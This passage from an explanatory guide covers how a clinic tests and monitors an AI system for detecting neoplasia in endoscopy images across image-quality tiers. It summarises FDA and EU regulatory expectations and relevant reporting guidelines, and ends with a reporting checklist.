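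Measuring sensitivity takes much longer when disease is rare. If one patient in 100 has neoplasia, a silent test of 300 patients would include only about three cases. The clinic can add stored recordings of patients whose neoplasia was later confirmed by a laboratory, asking referral hospitals for the tissue results. It should look especially for patients who were diagnosed soon after an examination that found nothing. Without them, the local cases will include only lesions that a doctor spotted, which are probably the easier ones.

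Once the system is in use, the clinic should keep grading a sample of images for quality. Suppose 10% of images are normally in the low tier and raters grade 200 a month, each from a different patient. Chance alone would rarely push the monthly low-tier share above 16%, so a higher figure is a reason to investigate possible causes, such as a new camera, a software update or new staff.

The clinic should also record every confirmed miss and false alarm, along with the image's tier, and compare the alarm rate in each tier with that tier's usual rate. After an update to the AI, the clinic can run the new version on a fixed set of local images with known diagnoses and compare its results with the old version's. It should not give these images to the manufacturer, because a system tuned to them would do better on them than on images from new patients.

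A clinic can't assume the manufacturer does this monitoring. According to the FDA's draft guidance, the agency generally does not require a performance monitoring plan for devices submitted through the 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to ones already on the market. The draft also warns that users may be less likely to notice a change in performance when the AI is part of a highly automated process.

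### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The main US document is the FDA's nonbinding draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The FDA first put the final version on its lower-priority B-list, then made it the priority that Taylor reported.

The draft covers several points that bear on image quality. The FDA asks manufacturers to

- describe the "data acquisition equipment and conditions" behind their training and test data;
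- explain any quality control applied to the input, and how its measures fit the intended patients and setting;
- assess, where the risk warrants it, how the system copes with "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use";
- plan subgroup analyses that generally cover the equipment and, where relevant, the user's level of skill;
- list the compatible devices and acceptable acquisition protocols in the labeling, and give confidence intervals for all performance estimates.

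The draft also suggests testing in different kinds of hospital, such as large academic and community hospitals, and says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. Its sections on labeling, data management, validation and monitoring don't mention quality tiers. But it says the subgroup plan should also include "other relevant confounding factors that may impact the device performance", and image quality is such a factor. A subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically powered result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. A manufacturer could therefore report a small low-quality tier with a wide interval, if it did not claim that the system works well on poor images.

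US rules for AI in pathology come closer to requiring quality tiers. Homeyer and colleagues describe requirements that the FDA set when it authorized the first AI product for pathology in 2021. Test sets should include "clinical specimens with defined, clinically relevant, and challenging characteristics", and manufacturers should report results separately for relevant subsets. The labeling should state limitations, such as poor image quality, that could make the software fail.

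In 2022, Homeyer and colleagues found that the EU regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers AI for tissue images, set no specific requirements for test sets. The AI law that the EU was then considering would have required test data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The EU adopted a revised version in 2024, so manufacturers need to work from the final text. Because a low-quality tier is meant to include flawed images, a sensible reading of "free of errors" is that the diagnoses and quality labels should be correct, while the images should be as flawed as those in practice. Homeyer and colleagues also concluded that neither US nor EU rules clearly specified how to meet or verify their requirements.

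Voluntary guidance addresses image quality more directly. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues, 2021) bases its recommendations on five European projects on medical imaging. It recommends that developers examine how variations in image quality and protocols affect fairness between centers, and whether a system works fairly with lower-quality equipment, such as that in poorer countries. Its advice on fairness does not specify how to divide images by quality.

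Three reporting guidelines are especially relevant to these studies. STARD-AI is for diagnostic accuracy studies of AI, CLAIM is for AI in medical imaging, and QUAIDE is for preclinical studies of AI in diagnostic endoscopy. Testers should use the one that fits their study, but they may have to add details about the tiers. For example, Jong and colleagues followed QUAIDE in the August study, but the main article does not give the tier cut-offs that a clinic would need.

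### A reporting checklist

Testers can fill in the rows up to "Limits", and the clinic can add the rest.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| System | Name, version, operating threshold, and whether it assists or replaces a human reader |
| Images | Matched, routine or synthetic; dates, sites, operators, devices and settings; how testers selected them and kept them separate from training patients |
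| Quality criteria | Scale and version, cut-offs between tiers, and example images |
| Quality labels | Number of raters, what they knew about the case, and a full table of their agreement |
| Reference standard | How testers established the diagnosis, and whether it was independent of the test image and the AI |
| Cases | Diseased and healthy patients and images in each tier, with disease severity, device and cause of poor quality |
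| Accuracy | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC in each tier, with intervals that allow for several images per patient |
| Difference between tiers | The comparison planned in advance, the size of the drop and its interval |
| Faults | Sensitivity and specificity for each common fault |
| Ungradable images | Number among diseased and healthy patients, results of repeat attempts, and what happened to patients without a usable image |
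| Limits | Patients, devices and faults that the test did not cover |
| Local tier mix | How the clinic measured it, and the mix among diseased and healthy patients |
| Local estimate | Weighted sensitivity and specificity, disease rate, PPV and false alarms per examination |
| Decision | Minimum for each tier and for the average, when the clinic set them, and what it decided |
| Silent test | Number of cases, alarm rate in each tier against the expected rate, and confirmed misses |
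| Monitoring | Who checks the tier mix and errors, how often, and what result would suspend use |
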